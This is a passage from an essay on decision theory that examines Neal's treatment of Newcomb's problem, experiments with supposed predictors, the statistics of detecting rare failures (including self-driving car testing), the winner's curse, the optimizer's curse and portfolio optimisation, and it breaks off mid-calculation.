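Almost everyone thinks the woman in Smoking Lesion should smoke. Neal tries to extend that verdict to Newcomb's problem by changing the case a little at a time.

In Neal's altered case, everyone enjoys smoking equally and knows that it doesn't cause cancer. The lesion affects how people reason. People with it tend to follow a rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking, while people without it tend to follow a rule that recommends abstaining. The tickle defence doesn't help, because both groups feel the same urge. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks that the woman should still smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without changing whether she has the lesion.

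Ahmed considers a lesion like this absurd. If it made people smoke, it would do so even among people who had never heard of the link with cancer, and EDT and CDT don't disagree about what those people should do. Neal replies that we can imagine a world in which everyone has heard of the link. Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion can't change which rule they use. Neal replies that, after 57 years of argument about Newcomb's problem, careful people can clearly be wrong about decision theory for decades.

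The altered smoking case, the impersonal problem and the standard one all have the same structure. Something the agent doesn't fully know about influences her choice and is also connected to the outcome she cares about. In the smoking case, she can picture having the lesion and not having it, and see that smoking is better either way. The problems with boxes are harder to think about because so many connections are possible.

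Neal illustrates this with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and whether they grew up reading *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. Someone predicts their choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these the predictor uses, or why it works. Neal thinks that if she did know, she would plainly do best to take both boxes, whatever the connection was, so she should take both even without knowing. On this view, people take one box because they have no clear picture of how the predictor works, and a concrete description removes the temptation to do so.

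### Must an evidential decision theorist agree?

The step from "whatever the connection turned out to be" to "without knowing" uses what Savage called the sure-thing principle. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* explains that, under this principle, anyone who would prefer one option after learning that an event had occurred, and also after learning that it had not, should prefer that option when she doesn't know whether it occurred.

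Ahmed rejects this step in a similar argument by Pollock, who imagined that the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and that the participant can take a genetic test. According to Ahmed, a participant who has seen the result faces a different problem from one who hasn't, because her choice no longer gives her any new information about what is in the box. Assuming that this makes no difference means assuming that EDT is wrong.

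Neal's own condition supports Ahmed on this point. Under EDT, a participant who learns her group and how the predictor treats it should take both boxes, because she now knows too much for the case to be a Newcomb problem. That doesn't show what she should have done before she learned it. The sure-thing principle also fails for a student whose studying helps her pass. She should study, even though she would go to bed if she already knew her result. A causal decision theorist will say the principle fails here only because studying causes passing, but the two sides disagree about whether causation matters in this way.

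The average winnings in Neal's two-group example show how little the concrete details settle:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each group, but one-boxers do far better overall because most of them are in the small group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A causal decision theorist compares people within a group, since taking one box won't move anyone from the large group to the small one. An evidential decision theorist agrees that the choice doesn't change anyone's group, but argues that a participant who doesn't know her group can use only the overall results in the bottom row.

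So someone who follows EDT can accept Neal's whole construction and still take one box. The altered smoking case is more awkward for her. Suppose it has the figures from Jeffrey's example, where abstaining is worth −2.5 under EDT and smoking −4.3. Suppose she can also pay for a test that reveals whether she has the lesion, and that paying for it isn't evidence that she has it. Once she knows the result, smoking is no longer evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she will smoke either way. Testing and then smoking is worth −1.7 minus the fee, so she would pay up to 0.8 for the test, even though it can't affect her health and she will smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational. She can answer that knowing the result changes what her smoking is evidence of, but that seems a strange thing to pay for.

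### Predicting by simulation

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that sorting could not produce an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, because a participant's choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor could foresee this only by measuring her brain in great detail and simulating both her thinking and the room she is in. Nobody can do this today, and it may never be possible.

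Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. If so, the simulated participant is conscious, and the woman deliberating can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Neal concludes, like the LessWrong commenter who discussed perfect simulation, that CDT recommends one-boxing. The advantage of one-boxing is about twice as large under EDT, which also counts what her choice indicates about the other version of her.

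The argument works only if the simulated woman cares what happens to the real one. If she cared only about herself, she would have nothing to gain as a simulation, so she should choose as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can't rule out being the real participant. Functionalism may also be false, in which case the simulation might have no experiences. If it has none, the woman knows that she isn't the simulation, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories.

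High accuracy also may not require simulation. If a population contained two equal groups, with 99% of one group and 1% of the other taking one box, a predictor could be 99% accurate just by identifying each person's group. Neal assumes that some people are too changeable to be predicted this way, which is plausible but is a claim about human psychology.

If Neal is right, we can't reason from nearly perfect predictors to mediocre ones just by changing the accuracy. The payoffs change smoothly between 77% and 99.99%, but at some point the predictor has to switch from sorting people to simulating them, and CDT's recommendation switches too. Someone could then take one box from the better predictor and both from the worse one without contradicting herself. One-boxers would lose some of their most persuasive examples.

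Making the problem concrete could also leave FDT with little advantage over CDT. If the predictor only classifies people by their traits, FDT may recommend two-boxing, as it does when the prediction is based on a taste for popcorn, and its followers then end up with as little money as CDT's. A defender could reply that the predictor learned from earlier participants, some of whom used the same decision procedure, but Neal finds it extravagant to suppose that one person's choice determines theirs. If the predictor uses a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends one-boxing. FDT would have an advantage only if the simulation were accurate enough to run the participant's procedure but not accurate enough to be conscious, and nobody knows whether such a simulation exists.

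Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Taking both boxes at random about once in 6,000 times then earns the participant an expected eight cents more than always taking one. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the majority still takes one, and the real participant occasionally picks up an extra $1,000.

Some puzzles may be impossible to build without simulation. In Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", the participant chooses her boxes and then has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. When a follower of CDT compares complete plans for both steps, each of the two best plans looks worse than the other as soon as she leans towards it. Neal thinks she would keep switching between them until her time ran out, which would make her choice effectively random. The puzzle requires predictions that are more than 75% accurate, and sorting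 could not predict random choices that well. Neal wonders whether the same is true of the boxes in Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer, but doesn't show that it is.

### Experiments with invented predictors

Researchers have put versions of Newcomb's problem to ordinary people, though without a working predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the early results. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* responded to an article on the problem, and 74% said they would take one box. In a 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants did. But some of them may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

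In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried to rule that out by making the predictor a computer program. Their 40 participants had already played several dozen games on a computer, most of them Prisoner's Dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points and Box B held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters also said that 92% of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. Twenty-six participants (65%) took only Box B.

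The program did not exist. Neal adds that only about a dollar was at stake and that participants probably spent little time thinking. It is also unclear whether they believed the figures applied to them personally. Ahmed suggests they may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they already knew what it had detected, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

Shafir and Tversky thought the one-boxers showed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something that has already happened, without actually believing that it can. They had seen a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma games, where some players betrayed the other player whenever they knew what she had done, even if she had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. They may be right, but anyone who believed the experimenters' figures and followed EDT would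 also have taken only Box B, valuing it at 230 points against 62.5 for both boxes. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the one-boxers were thinking magically or calculating carefully.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies. A majority took one box in the first, but a majority took both boxes in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. This suggests that many one-boxers in the earlier surveys were imagining a different problem from the one philosophers argue about.

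*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants. In the versions played for money, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. In the first study, 41 of the 100 people who believed that an AI system had predicted their choice took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 who knew that a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In the second study, with 601 participants, the share who took only Box B was 45% with an AI system, 42% with one that had first chatted with the participant, and 15.3% with a random generator.

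Naito and Shirado combined these two studies and found that a supposed AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who one-box divided by the number who don't. In the first study, the odds were 26 to 74 with the wheel and 41 to 59 with the AI, so they roughly doubled. In the second study, they rose about fourfold.

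The third study asked 303 people about imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a woman a job, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. She must now accept or decline another interview. Across three such stories, people gave something up in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

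In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. For about half of them, the program always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing became less common over the rounds, but 30.6% still one-boxed in the last. By then, anyone who had one-boxed in every earlier round had seen every prediction fail. Naito and Shirado compare this figure with the 15.3% who one-boxed with the random generator, but those people were in a different study and chose only once. Also, anyone in the fourth study's group who had taken both boxes in an earlier round had seen the program predict correctly.

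One-boxers gave different reasons for their choice. Some said the AI would foresee what they chose, so they should commit to Box B. Others thought the AI would expect them to play safe, so they did the opposite, although by their own reasoning Box B would then be empty. One-boxing with the random wheel also needs explaining, since EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes there.

Even with the AI, EDT didn't always recommend one-boxing. With prizes of $1 and $3, it does so only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that level, the expected payoff under EDT is $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so differences in trust in the AI don't explain their different choices.

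These experiments are good evidence about how people reason when they think something has predicted them. They don't show which choice is rational, and Naito and Shirado do not claim that one-boxing is irrational. They calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, but the calculation holds the contents of Box B fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. That is fair here because nobody had really predicted anything, and the participants' choices gave them no evidence about what was in the box. In the first study, the AI "predicted" one-boxing for everyone, so two-boxers in that group got $4 and one-boxers got $3.

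Neal's design would add the missing connection between choice and prize, and participants could be told truthfully how strong it was. The experiment would not have to cost millions. With a 77% accurate predictor and the same $1 and $3 prizes, one-boxers would average $2.31 and two-boxers $1.69, although Neal worries that people may not be choosing for the money when so little is at stake.

Shafir and Tversky came close to having such a predictor. After their experiment, they found a simple rule, based on the earlier games, that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule to fit those 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. But Neal thinks they might have found a rule that was much better than chance by announcing an accuracy, testing it and adjusting it.

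## How many real decisions would it take to expose a flaw in the rule?

In Neal's experiment, every participant would face a choice on which EDT and CDT disagree. The forum user who defended puzzles had a different test in mind, in which researchers repeatedly test a theory on ordinary problems. That user thought this would make a flaw much harder to find, but gave no numbers. The difficulty depends on how often two theories disagree and by how much. Nobody has measured either quantity, so any numbers we choose are only illustrative, but we can use them to see roughly how the difficulty grows.

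### Meeting a case at all

Suppose two theories recommend different acts in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. The chance of meeting no such case in *n* random decisions is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, that number has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Someone who makes 20 decisions a day would take about four years to make 30,000, while a program that makes a thousand a second would take half a minute. Rarity alone is therefore a much smaller obstacle to testing software.

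The calculation assumes that each decision has the same independent chance of being a case of disagreement. In practice, a Calvinist might meet such a case every day while her neighbour never does, and a test that followed only the neighbour would find nothing however long it ran. A tester also has to say which population the "random" decisions come from. That is the question that went unresolved in *How can we compare decision theories?*

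The same arithmetic shows how little a record without failures can prove. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, a failure rate of 3/*n* produces no failures in *n* trials about 5% of the time. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of the rule because some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out a rate of 3%. Likewise, a theory that has given good advice in 3,000 decisions may still give bad advice in 1 of every 1,000.

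The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using the limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations may give bad results. If someone initially considered every failure rate equally likely, after 3,000 clean decisions she should expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit. She should also use whatever else she knows. For example, we can work out from EDT and CDT themselves that they disagree about Newcomb's problem, so no number of ordinary decisions should persuade us that they never disagree.

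### Noticing the difference

A tester who meets a case where the theories disagree may not notice it, because payoffs also vary for unrelated reasons. Suppose the theories disagree in 1% of decisions and the better one gains 100 units more each time. Its average advantage over all decisions is then 1 unit. Suppose also that payoffs have a standard deviation of 100 units, so they typically fall about 100 units above or below their average.

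The tester gives each theory its own set of decisions and compares the average payoffs. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a formula for the number needed in each set:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the true difference between the averages. The other two numbers depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts. Setting *z*₁ to 1.960 gives her a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. She then needs

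*n* = 2 × 100² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 1² ≈ 157,000

decisions per theory. At 20 decisions a day, that is more than 21 years for each.

If she tests the theories only where they disagree, Δ is 100 instead of 1, and the formula gives 15.7, which rounds up to 16 decisions per theory. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are smaller than about 30, so 17 would be safer. Halving Δ quadruples the number of decisions, because the formula divides by the square of Δ.

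| Share of decisions where the theories disagree | Average advantage of the better theory | Decisions needed per theory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,570 |
| 1% | 1 | 157,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.57 billion |

The last row uses the same rate as the earlier calculation, 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about 30,000 decisions are enough to find one case where the theories disagree, but learning which theory is better from average payoffs takes more than a billion decisions.

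Only about 1,570 of the 157,000 decisions in the third row are cases of disagreement, and the rest just add noise. That is still a hundred times as many disagreements as the tester would need if she could identify them afterwards and ignore the other decisions. About 1,600 random decisions per theory would then be enough.

A puzzle case is drawn from the problems on which two theories disagree. Its author also stipulates the payoffs, which removes the noise, so a single case can show that the theories differ. The forum user was therefore right about random trials when the theories rarely disagree and the stakes are modest. The claim is weaker when the stakes are higher. If a bad choice lost 10,000 units instead of 100, the first one would stand out from ordinary variation.

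### Driving to safety

Developers of self-driving cars also have to test for rare failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

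That calculation is only for showing that the cars are no worse than people. If they are really 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are better, which would take about 500 years. If they are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks (Kalra 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*), but putting that many cars on public roads would be more than a trial.

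Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A much shorter distance was enough to show a difference in more common crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles of driving, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Repeated trials worked here for fairly common events and large differences, but Waymo still does not have enough miles to compare deaths on their own.

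### The option not taken

A bad decision may be harder to recognise than a crash, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The shop owner described earlier gains $4,000 by cutting her prices, whatever her rival does, and loses $10,000 if her rival cuts prices. If both cut prices, she ends the year $6,000 worse off, but her accounts don't show what would have happened if she had held hers. If her rival would have cut prices anyway, she would have lost $10,000, so cutting saved her $4,000. If her rival would have held prices too, she would have lost nothing.

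The theories also disagree about the missing outcome. A causal decision theorist compares the owner's result with what she would have earned if she had held her prices and her rival had still cut. An evidential decision theorist points to similar owners who held their prices, and whose rivals mostly held theirs too.

Testers can see only one outcome of each decision. They can partly get around this by assigning theories at random to a large number of owners and comparing the groups, although the two sides may still disagree about how to score the result. The comparison gives only averages, which include all the noise, and can't show which theory did better in any one decision. If testers could see both outcomes of every decision, with luck the same for each, they would see no difference wherever the theories agreed, and the first disagreement would reveal a gap of 100 units. If the theories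 disagree in 1% of decisions, about 300 random decisions would then give a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. A practical test needs more decisions than this largely because testers see only one outcome at a time.

### What else could have gone wrong

Even if everyone agrees that the shop owner chose badly, the fault may not lie in her decision theory. A defender of CDT has at least these explanations for her bad year:

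- She had a false belief. She may have overestimated how many customers a lower price would attract.
- Her preferences were different from those the tester assumed. She may have cared more about beating her rival than about making money.
- She framed the problem badly. Her rival may have cut prices in response to her cut, and she left this out.

Under the last explanation, CDT is not at fault at all. If her price cut raises the chance of her rival's by more than 40 percentage points, its effects cost her more than $4,000 on average, and CDT recommends holding prices. Briggs proposes this kind of redescription in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*. Any of these explanations might be true, but because a defender can nearly always find one, a single bad result is weak evidence against the rule.

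A careful tester could reduce the problem by recording the agent's probabilities, utilities and options before she chooses, then applying both theories to them. False beliefs could still favour one theory. If owners generally overestimate how much their rivals think like them, those who follow EDT will hold their prices too often and do worse, even if EDT is the better theory for someone with accurate beliefs. Puzzle writers avoid this by stipulating that the agent's beliefs are correct.

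### Aiming the test

A sceptic about puzzles could accept these numbers and reply that nobody has to test at random. Engineers use stress tests, which put a machine under conditions it would rarely meet in normal use. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They used police records to reconstruct 72 of the fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated each one with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

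The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided the collision in 82% of simulations and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind, as had happened to the original car. Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, say that observing events like these would otherwise take many billions of miles of driving. The simulation also supplies an outcome for the option not taken, which the tester can compare with what happened when a human was driving.

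However, people had caused these crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that software might crash in different situations, and that engineers who designed a system around 72 cases would risk overfitting it to them. They also ran each simulation only once, although the police reports left some details of the crashes uncertain.

Testers can target a test only if they know where to look. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the combination of rare dangerous events and the huge number of ways a traffic scene can vary. Testers therefore can't simply list the dangerous combinations. The search is much easier for EDT and CDT, because they can disagree only when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. A tester can go straight to voters, shop owners or Neal's boxes. But philosophers learned where the theories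 disagree by comparing them on paper, largely with Newcomb's problem, so a targeted test of EDT against CDT depends on the kind of reasoning that the sceptic wanted to replace. Testers also can't target a fault that nobody has thought of.

A targeted test also can't show how much a flaw matters in ordinary life. Sixteen trials per theory might reveal an advantage of about 100 units wherever the theories disagree, but that averages about 1 unit per decision if they disagree once in 100 decisions, and 0.01 if they disagree once in 10,000. Researchers on self-driving cars use models to estimate how often rare situations occur. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) presents a model of driver behavior, evaluated on a large set of real driving data, and uses it to generate rare situations and estimate their probability. This method improved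 on simple random sampling by a factor of about 10,000. The estimates are only as good as the model of drivers, and nobody has a comparable model of the decisions people face.

Simulating the option not taken is harder in a Newcomb problem than in a car crash. Whoever writes the simulation has to decide whether the prediction changes when the agent chooses differently, and that decision determines which choice earns more. Causal and evidential decision theorists would each reject a simulation that assumed the other side's answer.

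## Which faults has practice exposed that puzzles missed?

Most bad decisions don't involve predictors. A puzzle's author stipulates the agent's probabilities and assumes that she calculates correctly, so the puzzle can't show that people estimate probabilities badly or put them in the wrong place in the formula. The best argument for practical testing is that businesses and investors have made calculations that looked sensible and got poor results.

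When a decision goes badly for reasons other than luck, the fault may lie in one of three places:

- **The rule.** The agent would choose badly even with accurate probabilities and no mistakes in her calculations.
- **The inputs.** Her probabilities or utilities are wrong, or her list of options is incomplete.
- **The application.** Her inputs are good, but she combines them wrongly or can't finish the calculation.

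### Bidding for oil

In the early 1960s, the oil company Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid on in a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, it had bid too much and was short of money for a couple of years. Managers asked the research department to prevent a repeat. Three of its staff, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published their explanation in 1971 and called the problem the winner's curse.

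In these sales, each company submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose a lease is worth $10 million, but no company knows this. Each company's estimate is equally likely to be $6 million, $10 million or $14 million, so the estimates are right on average. Each company bids 20% less than its estimate to leave room for profit.

With three companies, there is a 19 in 27 chance that at least one estimates $14 million, and a company with that estimate will win. The winner's estimate is too low only if all three estimate $6 million, which has a 1 in 27 chance.

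| Companies bidding | Average estimate of the winner | Average profit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 million | $2.00 million |
| 3 | $12.67 million | −$0.13 million |
| 6 | $13.64 million | −$0.91 million |

The companies' estimates are no worse in the bottom row than in the top one. But the company with the highest estimate wins, and the more rivals it has, the further above the true value that estimate tends to be. Companies should therefore bid less when they have more rivals, although bidding more is tempting. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the economist John Kagel advises oil companies to lower their bids a little further once there are more than two or three bidders.

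Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give a formula for the size of the correction. Suppose that each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance ε of the true value, and that the company has no other information about what the lease is worth. If its estimate *x* is the highest of *n*, the lease is worth on average

*x* − ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

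Suppose *x* is $50 million and ε is $10 million. Before the sale, the company should expect the lease to be worth $50 million. If it has the highest of four estimates, it should expect $44 million, and if it has the highest of seven, $42.5 million. A company that bids $45 million against three similar rivals expects to make $5 million if it wins, but when it does win, it loses $1 million on average.

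Expected utility theory does not recommend that bid. The expected profit from a bid is

(probability of winning) × (average value of the lease if the bid wins − bid)

The overbidders had used the lease's average value over all cases, whether they won or lost. Their estimates were right on average, so the fault was in how they applied the theory.

This mistake resembles the one that Egan attributes to CDT in the case of Paul and the button. Paul ignores what pressing the button would reveal about him, just as the bidder ignores what winning would reveal about her estimate. But EDT and CDT differ on whether Paul should count that evidence, while both require the bidder to count hers, because both evaluate a bid by the probabilities of its outcomes, including winning a poor lease.

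Atlantic also misapplied the remedy. Before its next sale, Campbell cut the bids by about 30%, the geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, and the geophysicists lowered their estimates of the size of the deposits. None of them knew that the others were correcting for the same problem, and the resulting bids were so low that the company bought nothing. Campbell and Clapp later simulated the bidding 20,000 times to work out how much to subtract, and the company adopted a strategy of bidding about 30% of its estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

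### Did the oil companies really suffer from the curse?

*On Competitive Bidding* presents a model in which the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize, and finds that this holds well beyond oil sales. The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is harder to show that experienced companies repeatedly failed to allow for this tendency.

Many economists doubted the claim because it implied that companies kept making the same expensive mistake. They could also see another motive for publishing it, since oil companies could all pay the government less if they persuaded their rivals that everyone was bidding too much. Capen's recollections give this suspicion some support. A vice-president at Atlantic called the plan to publish "legalized collusion", and Capen agreed that lower bids would benefit the whole industry. However, Atlantic had used the strategy in its own bids since 1967 and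 was careful about what it disclosed, which suggests that its managers believed the analysis.

The sales records fit more than one explanation of the companies' losses. Kagel and Levin describe a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, which found that companies lost money on average on leases that attracted seven or more bidders. The winner's curse would explain this, but so would a mistake about the number of rivals. Most leases attracted fewer than six bids, so a company might have made the right allowance for five rivals and then faced eight. Hendricks and colleagues preferred this second explanation, which puts the fault in the inputs to the bidding decision.

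Researchers therefore turned to the laboratory, where they could control what bidders knew. In 1983, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A few very high bids accounted for much of the overpayment, and the students had no chance to learn from earlier rounds.

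Kagel and Levin gave bidders practice rounds, starting cash and full results after every auction. Over the first nine auctions, winners lost $2.57 on average, whereas bidders who made the proper allowance would have gained $1.90. Winners made a profit in only 17% of the auctions, and about 40% of the bidders went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry also overbid in similar experiments.

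People with some experience did better. With three or four bidders, they gained an average of $4.32 per auction, but with six or seven they lost $0.54. Kagel (2003), in a later version of *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, notes that they bid higher when they had more rivals, although they should have bid lower. Kagel concludes that they had learned to cope with a particular situation without understanding the principle. Trial and error may therefore not correct a fault in how people decide.

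### Disappointment without rivals

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that people can suffer a similar disappointment without competitors. A manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen project will usually turn out worse than she expected. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

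Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of 0, meaning the value that a complete analysis would find. The error in each estimate is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the others. The manager's expected disappointment is then the average of the highest of the three errors, which we can work out in a few steps:

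1. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size, ignoring the sign, is √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π ≈ 1.13.
2. For any three numbers, the three gaps between pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest. That distance therefore averages 3 × 1.13 / 2 ≈ 1.69.
3. The errors are symmetrical around 0, so the highest is on average half that distance above 0, which is about 0.85.

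The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30, it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post.

Expected disappointment can't be negative, even when the options have different true values. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

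The curse is at its worst when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A mistake in their simulation made the disappointment seem to fade too quickly, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave new figures:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
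|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap between options equals the standard deviation of the errors, the manager picks the best one nearly three-quarters of the time but still overestimates it by about half a standard deviation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the manager believed before the analysis. Suppose she thinks that the true values of projects like these are normally distributed, with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. If an estimate *V* has errors with standard deviation *e*, Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate of

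*m* + (*V* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Let *m* be 50 and *s* be 10. A well-studied project has an estimate of 70 and an *e* of 5, so its revised estimate is 50 + 20 × 0.8 = 66. A speculative one has an estimate of 80 and an *e* of 20, so its revised estimate is 50 + 30 × 0.2 = 56. The manager should therefore switch to the well-studied project. If her prior beliefs are accurate and she chooses by revised estimates, she won't be disappointed on average.

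The correction doesn't always change the decision. If all the projects have the same *m*, *s* and *e*, it pulls every estimate towards the average in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, which may not be a bad choice. Overoptimism can still be costly, for example if a company borrows against the profits it expects.

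The fault is in the inputs. Expected utility requires the average true value given the estimate. An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average when the true value is held fixed, but the manager doesn't know the true value. If she uses the unbiased estimate as the input to the formula, she will get the wrong answer.

The remedy also requires prior beliefs, and a commenter on the LessWrong post was unsure which to use. Ben-Haim raises the same problem and suggests setting a minimum acceptable value, then picking the option that could withstand the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still reach that value. If the manager needs at least 60, the well-studied project can fall short of its estimate by 10, which is twice its typical error of 5. The speculative one can fall short by 20, but this is only one typical error, so she should choose the well-studied project. If she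 needs 75, only the speculative one has a high enough estimate. This method doesn't require a prior, but she has to decide how much is enough, and she is no longer maximising expected utility.

### Optimised portfolios and equal division

The economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to divide money among investments to get the best balance of average return and risk. The method requires each investment's average return, how much that return varies and how closely it moves with the returns of the others. Investors usually estimate these from past returns. A rule that a rabbi proposed in about the fourth century is to put a third of the money in land and a third in merchandise, and to keep a third on hand.

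In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared 14 optimising models with splitting money equally among the assets. They used seven sets of monthly returns, covering US sectors and industries, stock markets in different countries, and US shares grouped by characteristics such as company size. Each month, they calculated each model's portfolio for the next month from only the previous 120 months of returns. They scored the results mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. They also calculated how well Markowitz's method would have done with the whole period's data from the start.

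| Data | Equal division | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz with past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 |
| International markets | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 |
| 24 US portfolios | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

Optimising a portfolio did far better than dividing the money equally when the calculation used hindsight, but worse when it used only the information an investor would have had at the time. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) reports that none of the 14 models tested consistently beat equal division.

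An example from the draft shows how a small error can do so much damage. Two investments both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first one's return at 9%. Under Markowitz's method, the amounts to invest are in proportion to

- First investment: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
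- Second investment: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

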